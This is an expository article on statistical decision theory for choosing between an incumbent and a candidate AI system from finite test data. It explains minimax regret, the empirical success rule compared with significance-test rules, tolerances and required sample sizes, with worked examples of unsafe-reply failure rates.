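# Choosing between two AI systems from finite test data: minimax regret and the minimum meaningful difference

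## The choice, the test data and the loss from choosing wrongly

An organisation that runs an AI system must sometimes decide whether to replace it with a new version, or whether to replace a safeguard, such as a filter that screens requests before the model answers them. Only one of the two options can be in service, and nobody knows exactly how often either would behave unsafely in use. The organisation has only a count of each one's failures on a finite number of test cases. Statistical decision theory is the branch of statistics that studies such choices, in which somebody must act on sample data and the best action depends on facts that can be only partly learned from the sample.

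Abraham Wald developed statistical decision theory from 1939 onwards and set it out in full in his 1950 treatise *Statistical Decision Functions*. Leonard Savage's 1951 review of that work drew attention to regret, the measure of loss defined below. *Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) recounts that econometricians mostly passed the theory over. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026) dates the current literature from a 2004 article in which Charles Manski used the theory to choose treatments for a population. Most of the worked results since then concern clinical trials, but the same mathematics applies if two AI systems replace the two treatments and test cases replace the patients.

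### Two failure rates and a test

Let A be the incumbent, the system now in service, and B the candidate that might replace it. A system's failure rate is the share of cases of a given kind in which it behaves unsafely. Suppose the cases are unsafe requests, which a well-behaved model would refuse, and a failure is a reply that supplies what the requester asked for. The gap, Δ, is the difference between the two systems' true failure rates on such requests.

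A state is a pair of true failure rates, one for each system. For example, A failing on 8% of unsafe requests and B on 6% is one state, and A failing on 8% and B on 10% is another. The decision maker first lists the states that might be true. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, assume no prior knowledge in their analysis of trials, so for two systems with yes-or-no outcomes the list contains every pair of rates between 0 and 100%. An organisation with good reason to think no candidate could fail on half of unsafe requests might use a shorter list.

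In the example used throughout, the organisation draws 500 unsafe requests at random for each system. A fails on 40 of its requests, or 8%, and B fails on 30, or 6%, so B's failure rate is 2 percentage points lower.

Those percentages are estimates, and another random sample of 500 requests would have produced somewhat different counts even if neither system had changed. Sampling error is the difference between an estimate and the true rate that results from which requests happened to be sampled, and the standard error measures its typical size. For a failure rate p estimated from n independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.2 percentage points for A and 1.1 for B. The standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 1.6 points here. The lead of 2 points is therefore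 only a little larger than its standard error.

Statisticians usually express this as a z-score, the observed lead divided by its standard error. Here z is about 1.24. The data favour B, but chance could explain its lead. If the two systems had the same true failure rate, B would still lead by at least this much in about 11% of tests (the one-sided p-value).

### Decision rules and the two errors

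A decision rule, fixed before anyone sees the data, assigns a choice of A or B to every possible test result. With 500 cases per system, each count can be anything from 0 to 500, so a complete rule must cover 501 × 501 = 251,001 possible results. Usable rules cover them all with a short instruction.

The simplest rule, called the empirical success rule, is to deploy whichever system failed less often in the test, however small its lead, and to toss a coin if they tie. The organisation deploys B under this rule. A more familiar rule is to keep the incumbent unless the candidate's lead is statistically significant at the 5% level, which for a one-sided test means a z-score above 1.645. The organisation keeps A under this rule, because the z-score is only 1.24. Since A failed 40 times, the organisation would have deployed B only if B had failed 26 times or fewer.

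The two rules therefore lead to opposite choices from the same data, even though the arithmetic is correct and the rules do not rest on different beliefs about the failure rates. Wald defined a rule as any mapping from data to action, and Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, stresses that this mapping need not include a conclusion about what is true. An organisation can deploy B under the empirical success rule without asserting that B is safer. It has to act either way, since keeping A is also an action with consequences.

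Either rule can lead to two errors: the organisation may switch to B when A is safer, or keep A when B is safer. If the null hypothesis is "B is no safer than A", the mistaken switch is a Type I error and the mistaken refusal to switch is a Type II error. The 5% rule limits the chance of a mistaken switch to about one in twenty and accepts whatever chance of a mistaken refusal results. The empirical success rule treats the two systems alike. Whether the incumbent deserves special protection is a separate question, and the organisation first needs a common measure of the loss from each error.

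### Regret

A rule for choosing between two systems should be judged by how much is lost when it chooses wrongly, as well as by how often it does so. Hardly anyone would notice if it picked the worse of two systems whose failure rates differ by a hundredth of a percentage point, but the same mistake would be serious if the rates differed by 10 points. Manski objects to judging a rule by its error rates because a given probability of error should be less acceptable when more depends on the choice.

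Regret combines the two considerations. Take one state as given, and imagine the organisation running its test and applying its rule over and over in that state. Sometimes it picks the better system and sometimes the worse. Its expected failure rate is the better system's rate, plus the gap multiplied by the probability of picking the worse system. Someone who knew the true rates would always obtain the better system's rate. The difference between the two is the regret of the rule in that state:

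regret = Δ × probability of choosing the worse system.

As an example of calculating regret, suppose the true rates equal the observed ones, 8% for A and 6% for B, so B is the right choice by 2 points. Across repeated tests, B's observed lead is approximately normally distributed around 2 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Under the empirical success rule, the organisation chooses wrongly when B's observed lead is negative. Zero is 1.24 standard errors below the average lead, so this happens with probability 0.107, and regret is 2 × 0.107, or about 0.2 percentage points. Under the 5% rule, the organisation chooses wrongly when B's observed lead is less than about 2.65 points. This threshold is above the true gap, so a wrong choice is more likely than not. Its probability is 0.66, and regret is 2 × 0.66, or about 1.3 points.

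In terms of failures, the organisation would on average deploy a system that fails on 6.2% of unsafe requests if it used the empirical success rule, and on 7.3% if it used the 5% rule, when 6% was attainable. Over 100,000 unsafe requests that is roughly 215 avoidable failures against 1,315. (These figures, like the others for the running example, are original calculations using the normal approximation, not published results.)

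Opocher imagines a policymaker who must compensate every person harmed by a wrong choice for the full difference it made. Regret is then the expected payment per person, and the maximum regret over all states is the largest such expected payment. He concedes that these payments need not exist, since a mistake may never come to light or may have no price. Rules can still be compared using this common unit.

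### How regret varies with the gap

The true rates of 8% and 6% were an assumption. The actual gap is unknown, so regret has to be calculated at other gaps too. In the table, A's true rate stays at 8% while B's falls, again with 500 cases per system.

| B's true rate | Gap (points) | Error probability, empirical success | Regret (points) | Error probability, 5% rule | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
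| 7.9% | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 7.5% | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 7% | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 6% | 2 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| 5% | 3 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 1.17 |
| 4% | 4 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| 3% | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

When the gap between the two systems is a tenth of a point, an organisation using the empirical success rule does little better than toss a coin, but regret is tiny because the worse system is almost as good as the better one. When the gap is 5 points, a wrong choice would be serious, but regret is again tiny because the test almost always identifies the worse system. Regret is largest at intermediate gaps, which are large enough to matter but small enough for sampling error to hide. Under the empirical success rule, it peaks at about 0.28 points, when the gap is about 1.2 points. Under the 5% rule, it peaks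 at about 1.34 points, when the gap is about 2.3 points, because a candidate has to be a good deal better before it reliably passes the significance threshold.

The regret of the empirical success rule is approximately Δ × Φ(−Δ/s), where Δ is the gap, s is the standard error of the difference, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The hump arises because the first factor grows with the gap while the second shrinks, slowly at first and then very fast. For a fixed s, regret is largest when the gap is about 0.75 standard errors, where it reaches about 0.17 standard errors. A larger test reduces the standard error, so the gap that produces the most regret becomes smaller.

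The same shape appears in published computations for clinical trials. Manski describes how he and Aleksey Tetenov compared the two rules with 145 patients per treatment, allowing every possible pair of success rates. Maximum regret was 1 percentage point for the empirical success rule and 5 points for a one-sided 5% test, and in both cases it occurred at an intermediate difference between the treatments. He places the peak for the empirical success rule at a difference of about 3 points and an error probability of about 0.35. The normal approximation gives a difference nearer 4.4 points and an error probability of 0.23, but the same peak height. These maximum regrets exceed those in the table partly because the trial is smaller and partly because sampling error is greatest when success rates are near 50%, far from the 8% of the running example.

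So far B has been the better system. If its true rate is 10% instead, and A's is still 8%, the 5% rule now has lower regret than the empirical success rule. Under the empirical success rule, the organisation switches to B by mistake with probability 0.13, for a regret of about 0.27 points. Under the 5% rule, it almost never switches, and regret is below 0.01 points. An even more cautious rule, which ignores the data and always keeps A, has no regret in this state but a regret of the full 2 points when B's rate is 6%.

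In Wald's procedure, as Manski and Tetenov summarise it, the decision maker lists the possible states and then eliminates every rule for which some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This removes plainly bad rules, such as deploying whichever system failed more often. It does not settle the choice between the empirical success rule and the 5% rule, because each has the smaller regret in some states and the decision maker does not know which state is the true one. The decision maker therefore needs a criterion that weighs the states against one another. Minimax regret is one such criterion, and it ranks each rule by its largest regret in any state.

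### Judging a rule before the data arrive

All these regret figures are averages over the samples the test could have produced. The 0.2 points for the empirical success rule average over the many samples in which B comes out ahead and the few in which it does not, weighted by how often each would occur. The actual test produced one sample, with 40 failures for one system and 30 for the other, and the 0.2 figure is not specific to that sample.

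Suppose that B had failed 39 times, or 10 times, instead of 30. Under the empirical success rule, the organisation would deploy B in all three cases, and the rule's regret in any given state would be the same. Yet anyone would feel more comfortable deploying B after 10 failures than after 39. Opocher says explicitly that the guarantee applies to the method of producing a recommendation, and that a policymaker cannot learn from regret how the recommendation from the sample actually drawn will perform.

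In *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, Gábor Melis of Google DeepMind (2026) studies how to compare the speed of computer programs, a problem close to AI evaluation. He distinguishes the pre-data question of how probable it is that a procedure will lead to the right decision from the post-data question of how probable it is that the decision just made was right. He evaluates his own methods by the pre-data question because benchmarking is repeated during software development and because he cannot model the testing environment well enough to answer the post-data question fully. An organisation that compares a new model version with the old one every few weeks is in much the same position, because it will apply its rule many times and experience the average result.

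Averaging over possible samples is more contentious for a single choice. Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, a probability distribution over the states that expresses what the decision maker believes before the test, and update it with the observed data. They see no reason to consider samples that never occurred. Manski quotes the statistician James Berger, who considered it "rather bizarre" from this point of view to average over possible data when the actual data are already known.

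In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) grant that it seems sensible to wait for the data when the decision maker does not have to commit beforehand, and they describe the use of pre-data criteria in such cases as controversial. They regard the pre-data view as appropriate when there is a real commitment, such as in the design of algorithms that will act on data not yet collected. A company that publishes its release rule before running the evaluation has made such a commitment.

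*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that reasonable decision makers may often want to depart from a rule that was optimal before the data arrived. For example, a drug regulator with a published approval rule might see the trial results and reject a drug that meets every condition. This problem is awkward under minimax regret, which has no standard criterion for choosing once the sample is in hand. A Bayesian can update a prior, but minimax regret in effect admits every possible prior. If the observed data could have arisen in every state, updating each of those priors separately leaves the decision maker with every possible prior again, as if the test had provided no information.

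Manski makes two replies to Berger. The first is that updating requires a prior that the decision maker finds credible, and Bayesians have long disagreed about where to get one. An organisation with no firm view of how a new model will behave may be unable to supply it. The second, which seems harder to answer, is that somebody has to decide how many cases to collect before there are any data to condition on. Anyone who settles on 500 requests per system because that ought to be enough has already thought about samples that might occur, and Berger accepted that such decisions must consider them.

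## The rule with the smallest worst-case regret

When an organisation tests both systems on the same number of pass/fail cases, no rule has a smaller maximum regret than the empirical success rule. The proof depends on a symmetry between the two systems. In designs without that symmetry, the rule with the smallest maximum regret can be quite different.

### The largest regret of the empirical success rule

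The previous section gave the regret of the empirical success rule as Δ·Φ(−Δ/σ), but wrote the standard error σ as s. The formula is exact if B's observed lead is normally distributed and σ is known. To find its peak, let x = Δ/σ, the gap measured in standard errors. Regret is then σ·x·Φ(−x), so we only need to maximise x·Φ(−x).

Its derivative is Φ(−x) − x·φ(x), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The first term is the extra loss from a slightly wider gap if the probability of error stays the same, and the second is the reduction in loss because a wider gap makes errors rarer. The two terms are equal at x ≈ 0.75, which gives the maximum of about 0.17σ reported earlier.

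### Why no rule has a smaller maximum

Opocher explains that proving minimax optimality requires an upper bound and a lower bound that are equal. The calculation above gives the upper bound, since the empirical success rule's regret never exceeds 0.17σ. The lower bound requires showing that every other rule has regret of at least 0.17σ in some state.

Statisticians usually find this rule by imagining a game. In *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026) describe the players as the decision maker and an antagonistic opponent called Nature, who picks the state and whose payoff is the decision maker's regret. Nature's payoff would be highest with a gap that is both wide and hard to detect, but wider gaps are easier to detect, so Nature has to compromise. The game is useful because, as Stoye (2007) states in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with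 Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, if a rule and a random choice of states are best responses to each other, the rule is a minimax-regret rule.

Let Nature toss a fair coin between two mirror-image states. In one, B is better by m = 0.75σ, and in the other A is better by the same amount. Suppose the decision maker even knows that Nature is doing this. After observing a lead of d for B, the decision maker can use Bayes' theorem to find the odds that B is really the better system:

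odds in favour of B = exp(2md/σ²).

These odds exceed 1 exactly when d is positive. With the observed lead of 2 points, they are about 6.5 to 1 in favour of B. A mistake causes regret m in either state, so the decision maker's best response is to deploy whichever system is ahead, which is the empirical success rule.

Because that choice is the best one for every possible lead, no rule has a lower regret averaged over the two states. The empirical success rule has a regret of 0.17σ in each state, so any other rule must average at least 0.17σ. Its regret is therefore at least 0.17σ in one of the two states, which gives the missing lower bound on its worst-case regret.

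The 5% significance rule, for example, has a regret of about 0.006σ in the state where A is better and about 0.61σ in the state where B is better. Its average regret is about 0.31σ, nearly twice the empirical success rule's average.

Statisticians call Nature's coin toss the least favourable prior. Nobody has to believe this prior, because its only purpose is to prove a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any rule. The two states are 0.75σ either side of zero because that distance gives the strongest bound. A distance of 2σ would also give a valid bound, but a much weaker one of about 0.05σ.

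### Pass/fail outcomes

Counts of failures are only approximately normal, and their standard error changes with the true rates. The mirror-image argument still works exactly if both systems face n cases. Take any two different failure rates, a higher rate p and a lower rate q. In one state A has the higher rate, and in the mirror state B has it. If A fails f_A times and B fails f_B times, the data are

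[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]^(f_A − f_B)

times as probable in the state where B is safer as in its mirror image. The quantity in square brackets is greater than 1, so the evidence favours whichever system failed less often, whatever p and q are. For rates of 8% and 6%, and counts of 40 and 30, the ratio is about 22. After a tie the ratio is 1 and the data favour neither system. Splitting ties evenly keeps regret equal in the two states.

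The empirical success rule with even tie-breaking is therefore the best response to every pair of mirror-image states. Stoye (2009) derived the exact minimax-regret rules for several sampling designs in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, and this is the rule for samples of equal size.

The proof also shows that the organisation can shorten its list of states without changing the best rule, as long as the shorter list still contains the mirror image of every state in it. If the list covers every pair of rates between 0 and 100%, the worst states lie close to 50%, and maximum regret with 500 cases per system is about 0.54 points. Opocher notes that critics of minimax regret often object to implausible worst cases, and a 50% failure rate is hardly plausible for a model that failed on 8% of requests. If the organisation is sure that both rates are below 10%, its maximum regret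 falls to about 0.3 points and the best rule stays the same. (Both regret figures are original calculations.) The rule would change if the organisation were willing to assume something about B that it would not assume about A.

### What "eleven" means

Schlag (2006) reports in *ELEVEN* that 11 tests are enough to limit the error to 5% when a decision maker compares two treatments with no prior knowledge. Each test is a single observation, and 11 is the total for both treatments. The error is maximum regret on a scale from 0 to 1, so 5% means an expected loss of at most 5 percentage points, not a 5% chance of choosing wrongly. In the worst state, where the success rates are roughly 61% and 39%, the chance of choosing wrongly is about 22%. Multiplying that chance by the 22-point gap between the success rates gives an expected loss of just under 5 points.

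Eleven cases cannot be divided equally between two systems, but the exact result covers a design in which a fair coin decides which system receives each case, much as a company might split live traffic between two models. A pass by B or a failure by A counts as a vote for B, and a pass by A or a failure by B counts as a vote for A. The organisation deploys the system with more votes.

A twelfth case would not help, because it can change the outcome only by turning a majority of one into a tie, which a coin toss then breaks. This is exactly as likely to correct a wrong decision as to reverse a right one. Stoye summarises this in a 2007 paper by saying that "learning only occurs with every other sample point". An organisation that wants equal samples can therefore test each system on six cases and get the same maximum regret as with 11 votes. With five cases each, maximum regret is about 5.4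 points.

These numbers are tiny because the tolerance, a loss of 5 points, is large. An organisation choosing between failure rates of 8% and 6% would find that loss unacceptable, and smaller tolerances need far more cases.

### Graded scores

Many AI evaluations produce scores instead of passes and failures. For example, a human or automated judge might rate the safety of each reply between 0 and 1. Under the theory, the organisation randomly converts each score to a pass or a failure, so a reply scored 0.7 passes with probability 0.7 and fails with probability 0.3. It then deploys the system with more passes. This method is often credited to Karl Schlag, but Guggenberger and colleagues trace it back to work from 1968.

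The method achieves minimax regret for two reasons. First, the draws leave each system's average unchanged, so the regret in any state with graded scores equals the regret in a pass/fail state with the same averages. The maximum regret is therefore no higher with graded scores than with pass/fail scores. Second, a judge might award only zeros and ones, so every pass/fail state is also a possible state for graded scores. No rule for graded scores can therefore have a smaller maximum regret than the best pass/fail rule.

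Yet the organisation is deliberately adding noise to its own data. Suppose A scores 0.7 on all five of its cases and B scores 0.6 on all five. After the random draws, the organisation would still deploy B about 37% of the time, so two teams with identical results could reach opposite decisions.

With very small samples, the random draws give some protection that comparing average scores does not. Suppose A always scores 0.999, while B scores 1 on five-sixths of cases and 0 on the rest. In a test of five cases, B avoids a zero about 40% of the time and then has the higher average, even though A is better by almost 17 points. The regret from comparing averages is therefore about 6.7 points, above the 5.4-point maximum that the draws guarantee. With the draws, five passes by B would usually produce only a tie, because A would usually pass all five cases too. With 500 cases per system, the regret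 from comparing averages is only about 0.07 points in the worst state of this kind, well below the guaranteed maximum of 0.54, so an organisation with hundreds of cases has little reason to randomise its scores. (The figures in this example and the previous one are original calculations.)

The result also applies only to average outcomes. Guggenberger and colleagues studied decision makers who care about a quantile, such as the median outcome or the outcome that only 5% of cases fall below. They found that, with a fixed number of observations on each treatment, every rule has the same maximum regret, equal to the full range of possible outcomes, so minimax regret provides no basis for preferring a rule that uses the data to one that ignores it.

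To see why, suppose we compare medians on a pass/fail test where A passes 50.1% of cases and B passes 49%. The median outcome is a pass under A and a failure under B, so the medians are as far apart as they could be, although the systems are almost impossible to tell apart in a test. The worst case can therefore be a gap that is both wide and hard to detect. Organisations that care most about the tail of the distribution need a different criterion or further assumptions.

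### Unequal numbers of cases

An incumbent has often been tested many more times than its proposed replacement. Swapping the two systems' true rates then doesn't produce a mirror-image problem, because the incumbent's rate is still easier to estimate.

In *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments*, Masten (2023) calculated the maximum regret of three rules in small unequal samples. The table shows his results, in percentage points, when candidate B has one test case and incumbent A has 1 to 20.

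| Cases for A | Empirical success | Rates pulled towards 50% | Vote-counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 10.8 | 20.9 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 10.6 | 26.3 |
| 20 | 19.2 | 11.1 | 30.9 |

Under the empirical success rule, maximum regret rises as the organisation collects more data about A. Suppose B passes its one case, so its observed success rate is 100%. If A has also passed its only case, the systems tie and A has an even chance of staying. If A has passed 19 cases out of 20, its observed rate is 95% and the organisation replaces it with B. Randomly discarding 19 of A's 20 results, following a suggestion by Schlag that Masten mentions, would reduce maximum regret from 19.2 points to 12.5.

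The second rule in the table is more sensible. It adds imaginary results, half of them passes and half failures, to each system's record before comparing the rates. The number of imaginary results is the square root of the number of real ones, so they matter most when the real sample is small. B's single pass counts as a rate of 75%, and A stays in service if it passed at least 17 of its 20 cases. In Masten's comparisons, this rule usually had the lowest maximum regret when the samples were very unequal. The empirical success rule did slightly better for some less unequal samples, such as 10 cases against 20.

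The vote-counting rule is optimal when a coin flip assigns each case to a system. It subtracts each system's failures from its passes and selects the system with the larger difference, which can give startling answers in other designs. Masten discusses an example of Manski's in which one treatment succeeds 550 times out of 1,000 and the other 99 times out of 100. The first has 100 more successes than failures and the second has 98 more, so the rule selects the treatment that works 55% of the time. A fair coin would practically never divide 1,100 cases this unevenly, so such results hardly affect the rule's regret in the design for which it is optimal. An organisation that fixes unequal sample sizes in advance should not use it.

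Masten also found that equal samples were essentially always better for a given total sample size. With six cases, an organisation using the empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 14.3 points if it splits them five and one, and 7.1 points if it splits them three and three.

### An incumbent whose rate is already known

After millions of requests, an organisation may know the failure rate of its incumbent, A, almost exactly and need to test only the candidate, B. Econometricians call this "testing an innovation". Because only B's failure rate is unknown, the decision maker can consider only threshold rules, which deploy B if it fails fewer than some number of times, keep A if B fails more often, and perhaps randomise at the threshold. The best threshold makes the largest regret from wrongly deploying B equal to the largest regret from wrongly keeping A.

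Suppose A is known to fail on 8% of requests and B is tested on 12 requests. A single failure would give B an observed rate of 8.3%, which is above A's rate, so under the empirical success rule the organisation deploys B only if it never fails. Maximum regret is then about 1.6 points. It occurs when B's true rate is about 3.6%, because the organisation too often rejects the better system. The largest regret from a mistaken switch is only about 1.0 points. Sometimes deploying B after a single failure lowers the first regret and raises the second. If the organisation does this with a probability of about 0.16, both are about 1.4 points, and no rule has a smaller maximum.

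The difference can be much larger with a single test case. If the organisation knows A's rate exactly but deploys B whenever B passes its one case, regret can approach 25 points. The minimax-regret rule never exceeds about 9 points, whatever A's rate is. When A passes about 76% of cases, for instance, the organisation deploys B after a pass only about 62% of the time. Exact knowledge of A thus reduces maximum regret from the 12.5 points attainable with one case each, provided that the organisation does not treat one pass as a 100% success rate. (The figures for a known incumbent are original calculations.)

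With 500 test requests, the best threshold is so close to the incumbent's known rate that the empirical success rule's worst-case regret is only slightly higher than the minimum.

### Large samples

Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter proved in 2009 that the empirical success rule approaches optimality under minimax regret as samples grow, for two treatments with a wide range of outcome distributions. Their result does not require scores to lie between fixed limits or the two samples to be equal in size.

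Masten explains Hirano and Porter's method, which follows the statistician Lucien Le Cam. If the true gap stayed fixed while the samples grew, every reasonable rule would eventually choose correctly, and the rules could not be told apart. Hirano and Porter let the gap shrink in proportion to the standard error so that the choice stays difficult. In the limit, the sample is equivalent to a single draw from a normal distribution centred on the unknown truth. They solved that simpler problem and showed that the empirical success rule attains the same performance as the samples grow.

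The proof with two mirror-image states also works for unequal samples in this limit. The two states still have equal and opposite gaps, but each system's share of the gap is now proportional to its squared standard error. If B has been tested on a tenth as many cases as A, B's rate accounts for most of the difference between the two states. The odds between the states again depend only on the observed lead, and the best response is to deploy the system that is ahead.

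The theorem does not specify how large a sample must be. Masten points out that the approximation may be poor when sample sizes are very different, as in the table above, and his own extension of the result to more than two treatments assumes roughly equal samples. Relying on the theorem should be safe when comparing 5,000 cases with 500 at ordinary failure rates, but not when failures are so rare that 500 cases will probably contain none, because the normal approximation then fails.

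### Computing the rule when no formula exists

For small unequal samples nobody has a general formula for the minimax-regret rule, but a computer can approximate it. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, do so by making the game against Nature a finite one and playing it repeatedly. Their method adapts an algorithm that the mathematician Julia Robinson studied in 1951. It has four steps:

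1. Choose a grid of possible success rates for the two systems, such as every pair of whole percentages, and any starting rule.
2. Find the state on the grid where the average of all the rules played so far has the highest regret, and add that state to Nature's record.
3. Treat Nature's record as a prior. For each possible test result, use Bayes' rule to find the system with the higher expected success rate. These choices form the decision maker's next rule.
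4. Repeat the second and third steps, averaging the rules as the rounds accumulate.

The highest regret of the averaged rule is an upper bound on the minimax value for the grid, and the lowest average regret any rule could achieve against Nature's record is a lower bound. The programmer can stop when the two bounds are close enough.

The third step makes the method practical. With five cases per system there are 36 possible results, so there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, rules that assign a definite choice to each result. Guggenberger and Huang avoid calculating the regret of every rule, because Bayes' rule finds the best response with 36 separate comparisons. They apply the method to two treatments with unequal samples and to tests of several innovations. They convert graded outcomes to pass/fail using the random draws described earlier.

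When the incumbent is known to fail on 8% of requests, the solution can be checked by hand. The calculation starts with the rule of deploying B only if it has no failures in 12 requests. Regret under this rule is largest when B fails on about 3.6% of requests, in which case the organisation would wrongly refuse it about 36% of the time. If that were the only possible failure rate for B, the best response would be to deploy B whatever the test result. If these two rules are averaged, regret is largest when B fails every time, and it reaches 46 points.

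The early rounds swing like this, but the averages converge. In the solution, Nature chooses a failure rate of about 3.7% with probability 0.64 and about 16% with probability 0.36. Against that prior, the decision maker should deploy B after no failures and refuse it after two or more. After exactly one failure, the two choices have equal expected losses. The 0.16 probability of deploying B after one failure is the share of rounds in which deploying was the best response to that result.

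## Tolerances and the number of test cases they require

The minimax-regret rule gives the smallest maximum regret possible with the data an organisation has, but that maximum may still be too large to accept. With one test case per system, for example, it is 12.5 points. An organisation that has not yet run its test can decide how much maximum regret it will accept and work out how many cases it needs.

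### Epsilon-optimality

The tolerance, ε, is the largest maximum regret the organisation will accept. Manski and Tetenov call a rule ε-optimal if its expected outcome is within ε of the better option's outcome in every state. For failure rates, this means that in every state

expected failure rate under the rule ≤ the better system's failure rate + ε.

The difference between those two failure rates is the rule's regret, so a rule is ε-optimal exactly when its maximum regret across all states is at most ε. If the minimax-regret rule does not meet this tolerance with a given number of cases, no other rule does, and the organisation must collect more cases or accept more regret.

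Any rule meets the tolerance when the two systems' true failure rates differ by no more than ε. If the tolerance is 1 point and the true failure rates are 8% and 7.5%, an organisation that always picked the worse system would still be within it.

### A general bound

For outcomes between 0 and 1 and n cases per system, Manski and Tetenov give an upper bound on the maximum regret of the empirical success rule:

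maximum regret ≤ (2e)^(−1/2) · n^(−1/2) ≈ 0.43/√n,

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The bound covers graded scores as well as passes and failures.

The bound comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, which limits the probability that an average of independent, bounded observations is far from its expected value. When the organisation compares two averages of n cases each, and the true gap is Δ, the worse system scores at least as well as the better one with probability at most exp(−nΔ²). Regret is therefore at most Δ·exp(−nΔ²), which is largest when Δ = 1/√(2n). Substituting that gap gives the bound, 1/√(2en). To keep it at or below a tolerance ε, the organisation needs n ≥ 1/(2eε²), or about 0.18/ε², so halving the tolerance quadruples the number of cases.

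The bound is valid but loose. At the gap where it peaks, Hoeffding's inequality caps the error probability at 61%, while the normal approximation gives about 16% for pass/fail outcomes with pass rates near 50%. Manski and Tetenov mention a sharper inequality that could lower the regret bound by up to 23.5%, and a reduction of that size would reduce the number of test cases needed by about two-fifths.

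The general approach is more useful with more than two systems, because exact calculations are harder. For K ≥ 4 systems, Manski and Tetenov show that (ln K)/ε² cases per system are enough for a tolerance of ε. Five systems and a tolerance of 1 point require about 16,100 cases per system by this formula.

### Exact sample sizes

For two systems with pass/fail outcomes, maximum regret can be computed directly instead of bounded with an inequality. Manski and Tetenov computed it for each rule over every possible pair of pass rates, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and recorded the first n at which maximum regret was within the tolerance. The table gives their results as cases per system.

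| Tolerance ε (points) | Empirical success rule | 5% test rule | 1% test rule | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 | 1,840 |
| 3 | 17 | 382 | 879 | 205 |
| 5 | 6 | 138 | 310 | 74 |
| 10 | 2 | 33 | 79 | 19 |
| 15 | 1 | 16 | 35 | 9 |

An organisation that uses the 5% rule needs well over ten times as many cases as one that uses the empirical success rule at every tolerance, and about 24 times as many at 1 point. Tetenov (2017) explains why in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*. With the same number of cases, the maximum regret of the 5% rule is about five times that of the empirical success rule. Maximum regret falls with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to a fifth takes about 25 times as many. In the normal approximation, the two maxima are 0.84 and 0.17 standard errors, so their ratio is 4.9 and its square is 24.

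With the running example's 500 cases per system, the 5% rule has a maximum regret of about 2.6 points over all pairs of rates, against about 0.5 for the empirical success rule. The empirical success rule thus meets a tolerance of 1 point easily, while the 5% rule misses even a tolerance of 2. It would need about 12,000 cases per system to match the empirical success rule's 0.5 points. (These figures are original calculations.)

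The choice of criterion can greatly change the sample size required. In a trial comparing surgical removal of lymph nodes with ultrasound observation for melanoma patients, the investigators used a power calculation and assigned 971 patients to surgery and 968 to observation. *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) reanalyzes the trial and concludes that 244 patients per option would have been enough for a tolerance of 0.85 points, which it derives from the investigators' own assumptions.

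The count of 244 also allows for a side effect. Surgery can cause chronic swelling, and the reanalysis values this harm at a fifth of the difference between surviving three years and not surviving. If survival were the only outcome, about 200 patients per option would be enough (an original calculation), but the swelling makes outcomes after surgery more variable. Testing a safeguard that blocks harmless requests may also take more cases if the organisation counts each wrongful refusal as some fraction of an unsafe reply, because the combined score has a wider range than a pass/fail result.

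### What the guarantee permits

A tolerance of 1 point does not mean that the organisation will choose correctly 99% of the time. The limit applies to the gap times the error probability, so an ε-optimal rule guarantees only that

probability of choosing the worse system ≤ ε/Δ.

The table compares this ceiling with the actual error probability of the empirical success rule at 145 cases per system, for pairs of rates centred on 50%. (The last column is an original calculation using the normal approximation.)

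| Gap (points) | Highest error probability allowed | Error probability with 145 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% |
| 4.4 | 23% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 4% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.03% |

Regret is largest at a gap of 4.4 points, where a test of 145 cases has a 23% chance of picking the worse system. That might surprise someone who heard only that the test was "near-optimal to within one point". If a gap of 4 points would be serious for the people affected, the organisation should choose a smaller tolerance. A tolerance of 0.2 points would limit the error probability at a 4-point gap to 5%, but would require about 3,600 cases per system when any pair of rates is possible (an original calculation).

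### Testing both systems on the same cases

So far each system has faced its own random sample of requests. In a paired test both systems face the same requests, and only those on which exactly one of them fails help to separate them. If d is the share of such disagreements, the standard error of the observed lead is

σ = √((d − Δ²)/n),

where n is now the number of shared cases. When the gap is small, the maximum regret of the empirical success rule is about 0.17·√(d/n), so a tolerance of ε requires about 0.029·d/ε² shared cases. The mirror-image argument for the empirical success rule still applies, because exchanging the two systems merely exchanges the two kinds of disagreement.

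Suppose that A again fails on 40 of 500 requests and B on 30, but the requests are now the same and 20 of them defeat both systems. A alone fails on 20 and B alone on 10, so the systems disagree on 6% of requests. The standard error of B's lead falls from 1.6 points to 1.1, and the z-score rises from 1.24 to 1.83. Under the 5% rule the organisation would now deploy B, although neither total has changed. Under the empirical success rule it would deploy B in both designs. The benefit of pairing for that rule is lower expected loss: with 6% disagreement, maximum regret is about 0.19 points, against 0.27 if the two systems' failures were unrelated. (The figures in this example are original calculations.)

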